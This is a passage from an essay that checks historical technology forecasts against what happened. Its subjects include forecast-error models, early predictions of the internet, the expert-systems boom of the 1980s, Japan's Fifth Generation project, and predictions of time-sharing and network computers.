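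Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, negative when costs fall) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage pushes the price up by 20% this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. Fitting a straight line, the more usual method, means assuming that the price will return to the line.

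The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks that accumulate before the target date. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the drift, because a small error in the yearly rate causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from the same few years, and is close to 1 unless m is small.

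Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of transistor price data give a drift of −0.50, or a fall of about 39% a year, and a K of 0.24. The central forecast is that the price falls to 1/148 of its starting level over ten years. With m = 37, the formula gives 36/34 × (10 + 100/37), or about 13.5. Multiplying its square root, 3.7, by 0.24 gives a typical error of 0.88 in the logarithm, a factor of 2.4. The price should therefore end up around 1/60 to 1/360 of where it began. A planner could use that range, because even its pessimistic end is a 60-fold fall. In 1965, Moore had closer to five yearly changes of data. With that few, and the same drift and K, the formula gives 60 and the typical error becomes a factor of 6.4.

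Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 test forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because good years and bad years each tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the transistor's factor of 2.4 to about 3.3. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to overestimate progress slightly.

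The test slightly favors the method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, which a forecaster at the start could not have known. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Expert forecasts also did badly on nuclear power, underestimating American costs by a factor of about three for several decades. The database also includes only technologies with long cost records, which people rarely keep for products that never sell. Even so, this is the best evidence for any of the six kinds of claim, and it covers chemicals and solar panels as well as chips. Forecasts of the computing power used for AI rely on the same kind of extrapolation.

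### Forecasting the internet and the pocket computer

Moore's 1965 article also made forecasts that were not extrapolated from a trend. He wrote that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", and to personal portable communications equipment. Both forecasts came true, though he gave no dates and left open whether the computing would happen in the home or on a central computer.

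*The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), by J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, predicted that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. Licklider and Taylor, who each directed computing research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, expected communities to form around common interests rather than common locations. They also expected small computers to relay messages between large ones, and a personal program called OLIVER to handle each user's messages and routine business. The agency's network, ARPANET, linked its first computers in 1969 and carried e-mail a few years later, so researchers could communicate by computer nearly on schedule, but the general public waited until the 1990s. OLIVER took longest, since programs that could be trusted with much of a person's correspondence began to appear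 only with the AI agents of the mid-2020s. Licklider and Taylor also predicted, perhaps not quite seriously, that unemployment would disappear.

In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser of Xerox PARC predicted that "ubiquitous computing" would become the dominant way of using computers over the next twenty years. Computers roughly an inch, a foot and a yard in size would share one network. Weiser was right about the sizes, since by 2011 people had smartphones, tablets and large wall displays. But he wanted hundreds of computers in each room, most belonging to nobody in particular, and so unobtrusive that people would stop noticing them. People instead bought one personal device, carried it everywhere and looked at it constantly.

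In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, predicted the "Daily Me", a news feed that software would assemble for each reader. Tolomia's survey for Quartz, *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were*, counts this as a success because billions of people now get such a feed from social media. But Negroponte imagined the software as an agent working for the reader, whereas the feeds people actually got are controlled by companies that sell advertising.

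Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead* (1995), written with Nathan Myhrvold and Peter Rinearson, described a "wallet PC" that would handle messages, schedules and electronic mail, store hundreds of photographs, show its owner's position by GPS and connect wirelessly to a global network. Apple introduced the iPhone twelve years later. Gates also correctly predicted that viewers would be able to choose any programme at any time, but he expected cable and telephone companies to provide this. Netflix, which began by posting DVDs, did more than any of them to bring it about.

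Gates made similar forecasts inside Microsoft. In *The Internet Tidal Wave*, a May 1995 memo to his executives, he called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC. He also worried that someone would sell a machine that was much cheaper than a PC but good enough for browsing the web, an idea that Larry Ellison of Oracle was soon promoting as the network computer. Luu judged that Microsoft's leaders had been uncannily accurate about the future and which technologies would matter, but that their dates were too vague to score. He credited their technical knowledge, their long discussions with one another and the information Microsoft got from its business. Even so, Microsoft's phone software lost to Apple's and Google's.

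| Forecast | Function | Mechanism | Industry | Adoption | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968 | Held for researchers, late for the public | Held: computers relaying messages | None made | Too vague to score | "A few years": about two decades late for the public |
| Weiser, 1991 | Held: linked devices in three sizes | Failed: shared devices that nobody notices | None made | Failed: hundreds per room | 2011: right for the sizes only |
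| Negroponte's "Daily Me", 1995 | Held | Held: software selects the news | Failed: the reader's own agent | Held | No date |
| Gates, 1995 | Held: pocket computer, video on demand | Held for the pocket computer | Failed: cable and telephone companies supply video | Held | No usable date |

The forecasters were most accurate about what the technology would do. They get rather little credit for timing in the table because they mostly avoided dates. Only two made a definite prediction about who would be in control, and both were wrong.

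### Confident dismissals, and a boom that was too long

Other well-informed people dismissed the internet in 1995. Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist famous for tracking down a hacker, wrote in Newsweek that year that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change how government works. He thought people would not shop online because they wanted to handle the goods, talk to a salesperson and pay safely. Quartz puts the number of internet users at about 14 million in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and nearly two billion in 2010. Newspaper circulation in most developed countries has more than halved since 2000.

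Stoll was right that online information was often unreliable and payment was insecure. He assumed these problems would keep people away, but people came anyway while engineers fixed some of them. His prediction that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher has held. Stoll later admitted the article was a howler.

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers together, made a prediction that was easier to check when he wrote in InfoWorld in December 1995 that the internet would suffer a catastrophic collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and consumed it in front of an audience. Stoll and Metcalfe both knew networks well, which counts in favour of Wise's view of expertise over Luu's.

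The optimists could be just as wrong. In 1997 Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden published "The Long Boom" in Wired, which promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. According to Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom*, the article predicted that Russia would have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005, that Americans would become more generous towards people left behind, and that humans would reach Mars by 2020. A sidebar listed ten developments that might spoil the forecast, including an uncontrollable plague and a Russian kleptocracy.

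Leyden later argued that the broad story had come true. Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion, and China's economy from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, with 800 million people escaping extreme poverty. He conceded that the forecasts about Mars and the climate had failed. He wrote that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form but had not stopped the overall story. Karpf replies that anyone who adjusts old predictions until they were right learns nothing from them. Karpf's argument is stronger, because if all ten spoilers can happen and the forecast still counts as correct, it is hard to see what could have counted against it. Leyden's strongest evidence is the spread of the internet and the growth of some economies. The forecasts about politics and generosity failed, much as Wise would have expected of predictions about a technology's effects.

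### Nielsen's forecast of interfaces without commands

In a 1993 paper, Jakob Nielsen, who researches how people use software, forecast that computers would work out what users wanted instead of waiting for exact commands. In a 1996 paper, he and Don Gentner added that language would become central to using a computer. Nielsen (2026), in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, scored 23 predictions from the two papers on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the average was 71%. He gave the prediction about language 95%. He gave only 25% to the prediction that people would spend years learning to use expressive interfaces, because the AI systems that arrived needed almost no training and helped beginners most. He cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% among the least skilled.

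The 71% includes no penalty for lateness, and Nielsen acknowledges the conflict of interest in grading his own work. In a table in the 1993 paper, he predicted that interfaces without commands would reach everybody in a generation starting in 1996, although he also wrote that a complete system was unlikely within ten years. The web and the touchscreen came next, and people still give commands on them by clicking and tapping. Under the scoring rule used here, the table's prediction is more than 25 years late.

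He was also wrong about how it would happen. Both papers assumed that a computer could act intelligently only on information that people had first organised for it, with standard labels for things like a document's author, topic and importance. The designers of the semantic web later made the same assumption. AI developers instead trained models on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and neither paper mentions machine learning. For instance, Nielsen correctly predicted that ordinary people would write their own programs, but he expected them to do it by drawing before-and-after patterns of pixels, whereas they now describe what they want in English.

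Nielsen and Gentner made one forecast in the other direction, writing in 1996 that a computer able to hold a normal conversation would remain science fiction "for some time yet". They proposed a simplified language for talking to machines instead. By Nielsen's count the forecast held for 26 years, so anyone checking it in 2021 would have found 25 years of evidence for it.

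## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1977 to 1995

Nielsen's assumption that people must organise information before a computer can act on it intelligently had dominated AI research since the 1970s. In the 1980s it led to a consensus that AI would reach business as rule-based expert systems, and governments and hundreds of companies invested on that basis. Software that gives expert advice to the general public did eventually arrive, but it came from a technique that the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored or dismissed.

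### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about one subject, and the inference engine is a general program that works out which rules to apply. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), in *Expert Systems*, a report for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, illustrated this with a toy program that uses 15 rules to identify animals. Four of the rules run roughly as follows:

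- IF the animal has hair or gives milk, THEN it is a mammal.
- IF it eats meat, or has claws, forward-facing eyes and pointed teeth, THEN it is a carnivore.
- IF it is a mammal and a carnivore, and is tawny with dark spots, THEN it is a cheetah.
- IF it is a mammal and a carnivore, and is tawny with black stripes, THEN it is a tiger.

The engine starts from a guess, that the animal is a cheetah, and works backwards. A cheetah must be a mammal, and a mammal must have hair or give milk. No rule can establish either of those, so the engine asks the user, who says the animal has hair. A cheetah must also be a carnivore. The user says the animal does not eat meat, so the engine tries the other test for a carnivore and asks about claws, eyes and teeth. If the answers are all yes, it asks about colour and spots. If there are no spots, it rejects the cheetah and tries the tiger, keeping the facts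 it has already established. This method is called backward chaining. Other systems use forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules fit until it reaches a conclusion.

Real systems also had to handle uncertainty. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, had a rule for patients with serious burns whose blood contained a certain type of rod-shaped bacterium. The rule concluded with a certainty of 0.4 that the organism was Pseudomonas. To set such numbers, doctors scored how strongly they believed a conclusion and how strongly they disbelieved it, and the certainty was the first score minus the second. A belief of 0.95 and a disbelief of 0.20 gave 0.75. Critics objected that these numbers looked like probabilities but lacked their mathematical basis.

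Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist whose group built MYCIN, concluded from such programs that a program's performance depended mainly on how much it knew and how good that knowledge was. AI researchers had spent years looking instead for powerful methods of search and reasoning. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum described the new craft of "knowledge engineering", which meant acquiring specialists' knowledge, representing it in a program and using it to build lines of reasoning. His group also removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the engine, so that other people could load it with rules about other subjects. This supported his view, because the same simple engine could be reused with new knowledge.

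### What people forecast

Feigenbaum's boldest claim was that a few hundred well-chosen rules would let a program match the decisions of a high-performing professional. He still believes this, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum set no date by which software would do this across the professions.

In October 1981, Japan's government and industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a plan of about ten years meant to yield commercial products by the mid-1990s. The new computers would draw logical inferences, manage large knowledge bases and understand speech, pictures and ordinary language. The planners wanted Japanese industry to lead the world in information technology.

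Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response. He warned that Japan would overtake American computing as it had overtaken American television and motorcycle manufacturing, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners assumed that existing techniques for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and they chose self-driving military vehicles as a test case. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and Europe launched a joint research programme called ESPRIT.

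An American industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, backed the most ambitious project, Cyc. Its leader, Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, wanted to give a computer everyday common sense, whereas ordinary expert systems each covered one narrow subject. He estimated that writing an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into Cyc would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that the system could then learn the rest from books and newspapers.

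Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, recalled a predicted market of $4 billion. In the late 1980s, market researchers expected European spending on expert-system products, then between $80 million and $160 million a year, to grow five- to tenfold by 1992.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best evidence for the optimists came from Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker. A typical order for one of its VAX computers involved about 90 components, which had to fit together physically and electrically. Mistakes delayed installation, and customers did not pay until the machine worked. Digital had tried three times to automate the configuration of orders with conventional programs. In 1978 it began working with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University on a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON. One rule added a regulator to the order if the power supply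 for a particular slot needed one and the order did not include it.

By 1986 Digital's XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, according to *Expert Systems*, an assessment by Xerox PARC researchers (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986). Digital estimated that XCON saved it $15 million a year, or more than $40 million together with a related system.

But Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into a product took more than 50 person-years, and managers almost cancelled the project three times because they had expected an "instant expert" and the prototype kept making mistakes. The program began with between 400 and 750 rules, depending on the account, and had about 2,500 by 1983, 3,500 by 1986 and 8,000 by 1987. Bobrow and colleagues attributed about 35% of the rules added by 1986 to new kinds of machine and 15% to extra tasks such as laying out cables. Almost all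 of the rest refined what the program already did. A single well-defined job in one company had therefore needed thousands of rules, which is hard to reconcile with Feigenbaum's figure of a few hundred.

Maintenance cost Digital about $1.5 million in 1987, a tenth of the lower savings estimate. Only a fifth of that work was on the expert system itself, and the rest was connecting it to Digital's other systems and data. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a team that few other companies could afford.

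Of the 41 principal expert systems that Chang and colleagues listed in 1983, only XCON had made a real commercial difference by then.

### Why rules were costly and broke easily

A knowledge engineer built a system by interviewing a specialist, drafting rules and running them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the error through the chain of rules that caused it and went back to the specialist to correct them. Specialists often struggled to put their knowledge into words that could become rules. Feigenbaum called this stage the critical bottleneck in AI. PROSPECTOR, a system for finding mineral deposits, needed about 100 person-years of work on its knowledge base, even though most of the geology was already in print. In 1983 a serious system typically cost a million dollars or more.

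Expert systems needed maintenance after they were built. Doctors discover new microbes and adopt new drugs, so a medical system's rules go out of date. A new rule can also contradict an old one. Several doctors contributed to MYCIN, but only one at a time was allowed to change it.

The rules also failed without warning outside their subject. Suppose a user of the animal program is looking at a leopard. It is a mammal and a carnivore, tawny with dark spots, so the program concludes that it is a cheetah. Every step follows from the rules, but the program covers only seven animals and has no way to represent the possibility of an eighth. If the user asked for an explanation, the program would list the rules it had used, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't already know the answer. Chang and colleagues observed that most real systems contained little information about their own assumptions,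 so only specialists could use them sensibly. This was a serious weakness because companies bought the systems to make up for a shortage of specialists.

Cyc was supposed to solve this problem by supplying the missing common sense. It now holds about 30 million rules but has not become the system Lenat described, which would teach itself by reading. Haigh suggests this may be partly because nobody could build a single consistent knowledge base. The consortium began to break up in 1994, and Cyc moved to a private company that still develops and licenses it.

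### What became of the systems, the market and the Japanese project

Gill conducted a telephone survey to find out what had happened to the commercial expert systems listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Few of these had failed because they performed badly or did not pay for themselves. The main causes were that users did not accept the system, its developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

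Some of the managerial problems in these findings resulted from writing rules by hand, so the technology was partly to blame. If a system needs constant correction by people who understand its rules, losing those people can end its use. A conventional program is also harder to maintain when its developers leave, but its subject usually changes less than medicine or a computer maker's product range.

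*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favourable picture. It lists 440 systems in use and calls them indispensable tools for effective management. But the count comes from published articles, and companies rarely publish one about switching a system off. Gill's figures are better evidence of how long the systems lasted, because Gill later asked what had happened to them.

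The expert-systems market was about a tenth of the predicted $4 billion. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), an industry newsletter article, estimated that American sellers of expert-system tools earned about $105 million in 1989, including consulting but excluding hardware and the systems that companies built for themselves. Makers of the specialised computers that ran Lisp, the main AI programming language, did especially badly because general-purpose workstations overtook their machines and cost much less.

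Researchers on the Fifth Generation project built parallel computers that ran logic programs, but ordinary processors were improving quickly and no important commercial product followed. The main programme ended in 1992. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. However, its speech recognition research went well, and some of the vehicle work it funded at Carnegie Mellon contributed to later self-driving cars.

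### How informed opinion moved

Chang and colleagues correctly predicted in 1983 that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within five years, and advised most companies to limit themselves to small experiments. They listed seven improvements the technology needed, including easier ways to collect knowledge and better handling of uncertainty. They thought only cheaper hardware was almost certain to arrive, and hardware did become cheaper.

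Richard Duda, one of PROSPECTOR's developers, thought the proper goal was a program that could read ordinary text, understand it and create its own rules. He considered it optimistic to expect this within 20 years, and said that if researchers fell short, expert systems might prove to be a passing fad. Expert systems did fall out of favor, and programs that could absorb general knowledge from ordinary text arrived about 20 years after the date he had called optimistic. These programs store the knowledge as numerical weights in a neural network instead of writing rules.

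Four years later the same consultancy reversed its advice. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) told companies that "now is the time" to start using expert systems. Charles Chang, who co-wrote the 1983 report, led the research. The advice changed because software with a ready-made inference engine now cost as little as a few hundred dollars and ran on ordinary microcomputers, and because the researchers had seen or heard of more than 200 practical applications.

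But the evidence was weaker than the conclusion. The researchers interviewed 58 organisations, most of which were already using expert systems or planned to, and 24 companies that sold them. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, but two companies accounted for 3,500. Among the foundation's own members, 13% had a system in operation and 62% were experimenting with one or still developing it. Only 9% thought expert systems would be crucial to their business within three years. The report, published in October 1987, also mentioned warnings of an "AI winter" and noted that the head of Britain's Alvey programme had lowered his market forecast. Several American suppliers went out of business in the two-year period around its publication.

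The Butler Cox Foundation correctly predicted that expert systems would move onto ordinary computers and merge with conventional software. Database products such as Oracle's later included rules as a feature. This helped database users but did little for companies selling expert systems.

AI researchers had seen the danger earlier. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel whose transcript was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, who feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. The panel also included John McDermott, the developer of XCON.

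Drew McDermott described a worst case for 1989 in which the military vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, Japan's government left computing, every start-up closed, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. He called this unlikely. Haigh writes that it was happening "just as described" by the end of the decade, which is a little overstated. DARPA did drop its vehicle, and funding shrank. But the Japanese project continued until 1992, and some start-ups survived, as did the expert-systems business of Texas Instruments, one of the companies McDermott had imagined pulling out.

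The trade press was slower to see the problem. In early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. announced that "the AI winter is over" and expected tool sales to grow by about a third that year. Its newsletter had also graded its own 11 predictions for 1989, rating eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. Those 11 did not include its sales forecasts, which had been too high in four of the five categories for which it gave unit sales.

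### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of AI, tracked down the original sources of famous predictions, and found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial systems. People often describe the decade as the second time AI researchers promised human-level machines and failed to deliver. But an earlier search for published predictions of human-level AI had found only three between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems.

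The excitement of 1956 to 1973 was greater and did concern general intelligence, but later writers have exaggerated it. A 1970 article in Life quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon, another pioneer, did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years, but he also explained which jobs people would keep because of their comparative advantage. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

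Some early predictions really were too optimistic. In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Muehlhauser also found that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly criticised the field's methods in 1965, and that AI researchers largely ignored or misrepresented him.

Haigh argues that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s and that the supposed first AI winter never happened, although other historians disagree. If he is right, the evidence for the familiar pattern of repeated booms and collapses comes mainly from the 1980s, and one case is not enough to estimate a base rate.

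### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software will match the advice of human specialists (Feigenbaum) | Function | Held for a few narrow tasks in the 1980s and much more widely in the 2020s; no date, so no credit for timing |
| A few hundred hand-collected rules will be enough (Feigenbaum) | Mechanism | Failed, except in a few narrow tasks |
| Computers that understand speech and ordinary language will be on sale by the mid-1990s (Fifth Generation) | Function and timing | Late by more than 25 years |
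| Logic programs on special parallel computers will make this possible (Fifth Generation) | Mechanism | Failed |
| Japanese industry will lead the world in information technology (Fifth Generation) | Industry | Failed |
| After 2,000 person-years of hand-coding, Cyc will learn by reading (Lenat) | Mechanism | Failed |
| The market will reach $4 billion | Adoption | Failed by a factor of about ten |
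| Expert systems will not revolutionise data processing by 1988 (Chang and colleagues) | Timing | Held |

The function claims eventually came true because language models learned from data to answer questions about medicine, law and engineering. In the early 1980s most AI researchers would not have expected this. Haigh notes that the main textbooks dealt entirely with symbolic methods, in which people write down the facts and rules. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich wrote two sentences on neural networks that learned from a random starting point, and concluded that "none of them have met with any degree of success." That was a fair description of the results so far, but neural networks did much better over the next 40 years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which groups of components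 worked together and no single one had a simple function, which describes a neural network fairly well.

Language models are useful largely because they draw on an enormous amount of knowledge, which is consistent with Feigenbaum's central claim, but he was wrong about how the knowledge would get into the machine.

### Senator's comparison with language models

In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compares the expert-systems boom with today's boom in language models. He describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, expectations collapse and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In realism, people gradually learn the technology's limits and use it as one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the excesses of the late 1990s. Senator hopes for realism but does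 not rule out explosion.

The similarities he lists include heavy investment, specialised hardware and great excitement among researchers. He also warns against building technology first and then looking for problems it could solve, which was common in the 1980s. He adds that a successful program may help little if it does only a small part of the job. For example, a program that diagnoses diseases saves a doctor little time because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work.

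The differences he lists matter more, and the first is scale. Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, more than 80 times as much after inflation. By his figures, 78% of organisations already used AI for at least one function. Today's specialised hardware comes from some of the richest companies in the world and works with ordinary computing equipment, whereas manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories.

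The way systems get their knowledge has changed most. Language models learn from internet text, which is extensive and easy to obtain but may be inaccurate. People could read an expert system's rules, but they lose that advantage with language models, whose knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights. Language models do remove the bottleneck that made expert systems so expensive. Digital needed dozens of people to maintain rules for its own use, while a language model developer can train one system for millions of customers and spread the cost among them.

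Gill's managerial causes of failure fit the present better, since staff can still reject a system and its developers can still leave. Senator cites an estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, though pilots are experiments, and many fail in any technology. Most of Butler Cox's members were also at the pilot stage in 1987. A similar disappointment today could badly hurt investors and suppliers without showing that learning from data had reached its limits. The internet, for example, kept spreading after the dot-com crash.

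## Thin clients and the move to central computing, 1961 to 2026

Cheap general-purpose computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines. They also kept a much older forecast from coming true. Engineers and executives predicted in the 1960s, the mid-1990s and 2005 that people and companies would stop owning computers and buy computing from a central supplier, much as they buy electricity, but each time most buyers chose their own machines. From about 2010 a large share of the world's software and data moved to central machines anyway, though people still kept powerful computers at home and carried smartphones.

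### How prices decide where the work runs

A computer has to store data, store programs, run the programs and draw the results on a screen. The user's machine can do all four, or leave some to a server, a shared computer that other machines reach over a network. Some thin clients only display the results of programs that the server runs. Others download a program from the server, run it themselves, and keep nothing once the user switches them off.

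Sharing saves money because most computers are idle most of the time. Suppose 100 people each need a processor for a tenth of the working day, at random moments. On average ten of them need one at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a thousand. A server with 20 processors serves them about as well as 100 separate machines. If a processor costs $10,000, sharing saves $8,000 per person, which pays for a lot of wiring. If it costs $100, sharing saves $80 per person, which may be less than the cost of a fast connection. The same reasoning applies to memory. Real savings are smaller because people tend to use computers at the same hours.

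Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry each second, also limits what a server can do. In the June 1996 issue of the trade journal Microprocessor Report, Gwennap expected most homes to connect by modem at 28.8 kilobits per second, while offices had Ethernet at 10 megabits. At those speeds, a one-megabyte program took more than four and a half minutes to reach a home and less than a second to reach an office on an otherwise idle network.

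Servers suit jobs that need a lot of calculation on a little data, and the user's machine suits jobs that involve a lot of data or must respond instantly. Work tends to move to the user's machine when processors and memory get cheaper faster than bandwidth does, and to servers when the reverse happens. Staff costs favour servers too, since a technician can look after a few of them more easily than thousands of desktops.

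### The computer utility, 1961 to 1979

In the early 1960s most computer users handed their programs to operators and came back later for the results. Under time-sharing, the computer switched between many users so quickly that each seemed to have the machine to themselves. The British mathematician Christopher Strachey presented the idea publicly in 1959, and John McCarthy, the MIT professor who had named artificial intelligence, independently wrote a memo about it. In spring 1961 McCarthy explained time-sharing in a lecture for MIT's centenary (an occasion described in the 2011 blog post *Fifty years of seconds*) and suggested that computing might one day become a public utility, like the telephone.

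Martin Greenberger, who edited the lectures for publication, examined the comparison with electricity in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964). He calculated that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions. But sharing a computer among many small users could multiply the real cost several times, because the machine did so much work switching between them. A supplier also could not store computing for busy hours, so it would have to own enough equipment to meet peak demand.

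Greenberger still expected an "information utility" to offer shopping from home, payment by card and automated share trading. He thought that by 2000, barring unforeseen obstacles, it might be as common as the telephone was in 1964. If private companies ran the industry, he thought one or two giants would probably dominate it, and his candidates included big users of computers as well as computer makers. In 1966 the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published a book on the idea, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits the book with anticipating much of cloud computing, in which customers rent servers and software over the internet.

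History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* recounts industry forecasts that were bolder and had earlier dates. In 1966 Manley Irwin of the US Federal Communications Commission wrote that data centres were expected to sell computing power to the general public within a decade. General Electric (GE) expected 75% of computers to support time-sharing by 1970. Business Week forecast that the market would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years. GE's planners assumed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power station.

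In 1970 GE sold its computer business to Honeywell and kept only its North American time-sharing operation. Telephone charges made time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer. Owning a computer was also becoming cheaper. Between 1968 and 1972, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers, which a single department could afford.

McCarthy kept to the idea and later described a home terminal with a keyboard and screen, linked by telephone to a shared computer that held books, newspapers, catalogues and airline schedules (McCarthy, 1972). Some 30 years later he added notes comparing the paper with what had happened, and claimed "quite a few prophet points". He was right about the uses, since people now do all of this from home, but less accurate about the device. In a 1979 speech (SAILDART, 1979), he argued that the home uses he had in mind did not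 require a terminal with its own computing power, and remarked that he had never used the power in his. Over the next 20 years millions of households bought personal computers for games, word processing and spreadsheets, which ran on the machine itself.

### The network computer, 1995 to 2000

At a conference in Paris in September 1995, Larry Ellison called the PC "a ridiculous device", too complicated and too expensive. Ellison was the head of Oracle, which sold database software for servers. He said that software and content would sit on the network, and that people would reach them through a terminal costing as little as $400 to $500. He said companies would also avoid support costs of up to $5,000 a year for each PC. Bill Gates replied that people would still need somewhere to store their programs and data. Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes Ellison's speech.

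The next month Ellison told the Guardian that companies would keep software on central servers and update it continuously, so users would get the latest version whenever they turned on their devices. The interviewer, Jack Schofield, saw a market for such devices but thought only a fool would say they would soon wipe out the PC business.

Ellison said openly in 1997 that the network computer was part of a strategy "to dethrone Microsoft" (quoted in Smith 2018, *The Oracle That Spoke Too Soon*). Oracle and several of its partners also had server software left over from a failed attempt at interactive television.

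In May 1996 Oracle, IBM and Sun Microsystems agreed on a common specification for network computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM, Sun, Oracle Agree on Net Box Standard*. Apple and Netscape joined them, and the partners gave it final approval in August. A network computer had to run programs written in Java, Sun's programming language, which worked on any kind of processor, but it did not need a disk. Gwennap pointed out that the specification was broad enough to cover most PCs. The parts for Sun's planned machine cost $445, which left little room for profit at a price of $500, though Gwennap thought the cost of parts could fall below $300 in 1997. A colleague calculated that by late 1997 a company could build a diskless, PC-compatible machine with a Pentium-class processor for $290. If that was right, the PC industry could match the network computer on price.

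Oracle's sales forecasts were very high and inconsistent. Its British marketing director hoped to win a quarter of the business market by the end of 1997 and about 18% of the home market by 2002 (Marketing Week, *Lean machine leads Oracle’s PC assault*). In March 1997 Ellison said that network computers would outsell PCs nine to one by 2000 (CMP Media, *Oracle CEO Ellison*, 1997). Four weeks later in Tokyo he said only that they would be the majority of machines sold in 2000, with sales of 100 million (The Japan Times, *Oracle head sees future in networks*, 1997). Together, a nine-to-one ratio and sales of 100 million imply PC sales of about 11 million in 2000, down from about 90 million in 1997.

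*Internet Appliance Market to Reach $12.5 Billion in 2001* (1996), by the research firm INPUT, forecast that internet appliances would take 15% of PC sales by 2000 but would not replace the PC. They would suit employees who mostly viewed information rather than creating it, such as insurance claims adjusters, and people who already used mainframe terminals. INPUT estimated that a PC cost a company $4,600 a year to support, against $1,200 for an appliance. A company with 10,000 PCs that replaced 15% of them would cut its annual support bill of $46 million by about $5 million. The forecast depended on developers rewriting their programs in languages like Java and on homes getting much faster connections.

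Manufacturers delivered 144,000 network computers in 1997, or one for every 625 PCs, according to a count by the research firm Dataquest cited in Tech Monitor. Dataquest expected 482,000 in 1998 and no significant market before 2000. According to a later ITBusiness.ca article, one of its analysts was already doubtful in 1997, when manufacturers showed a rival design called the NetPC.

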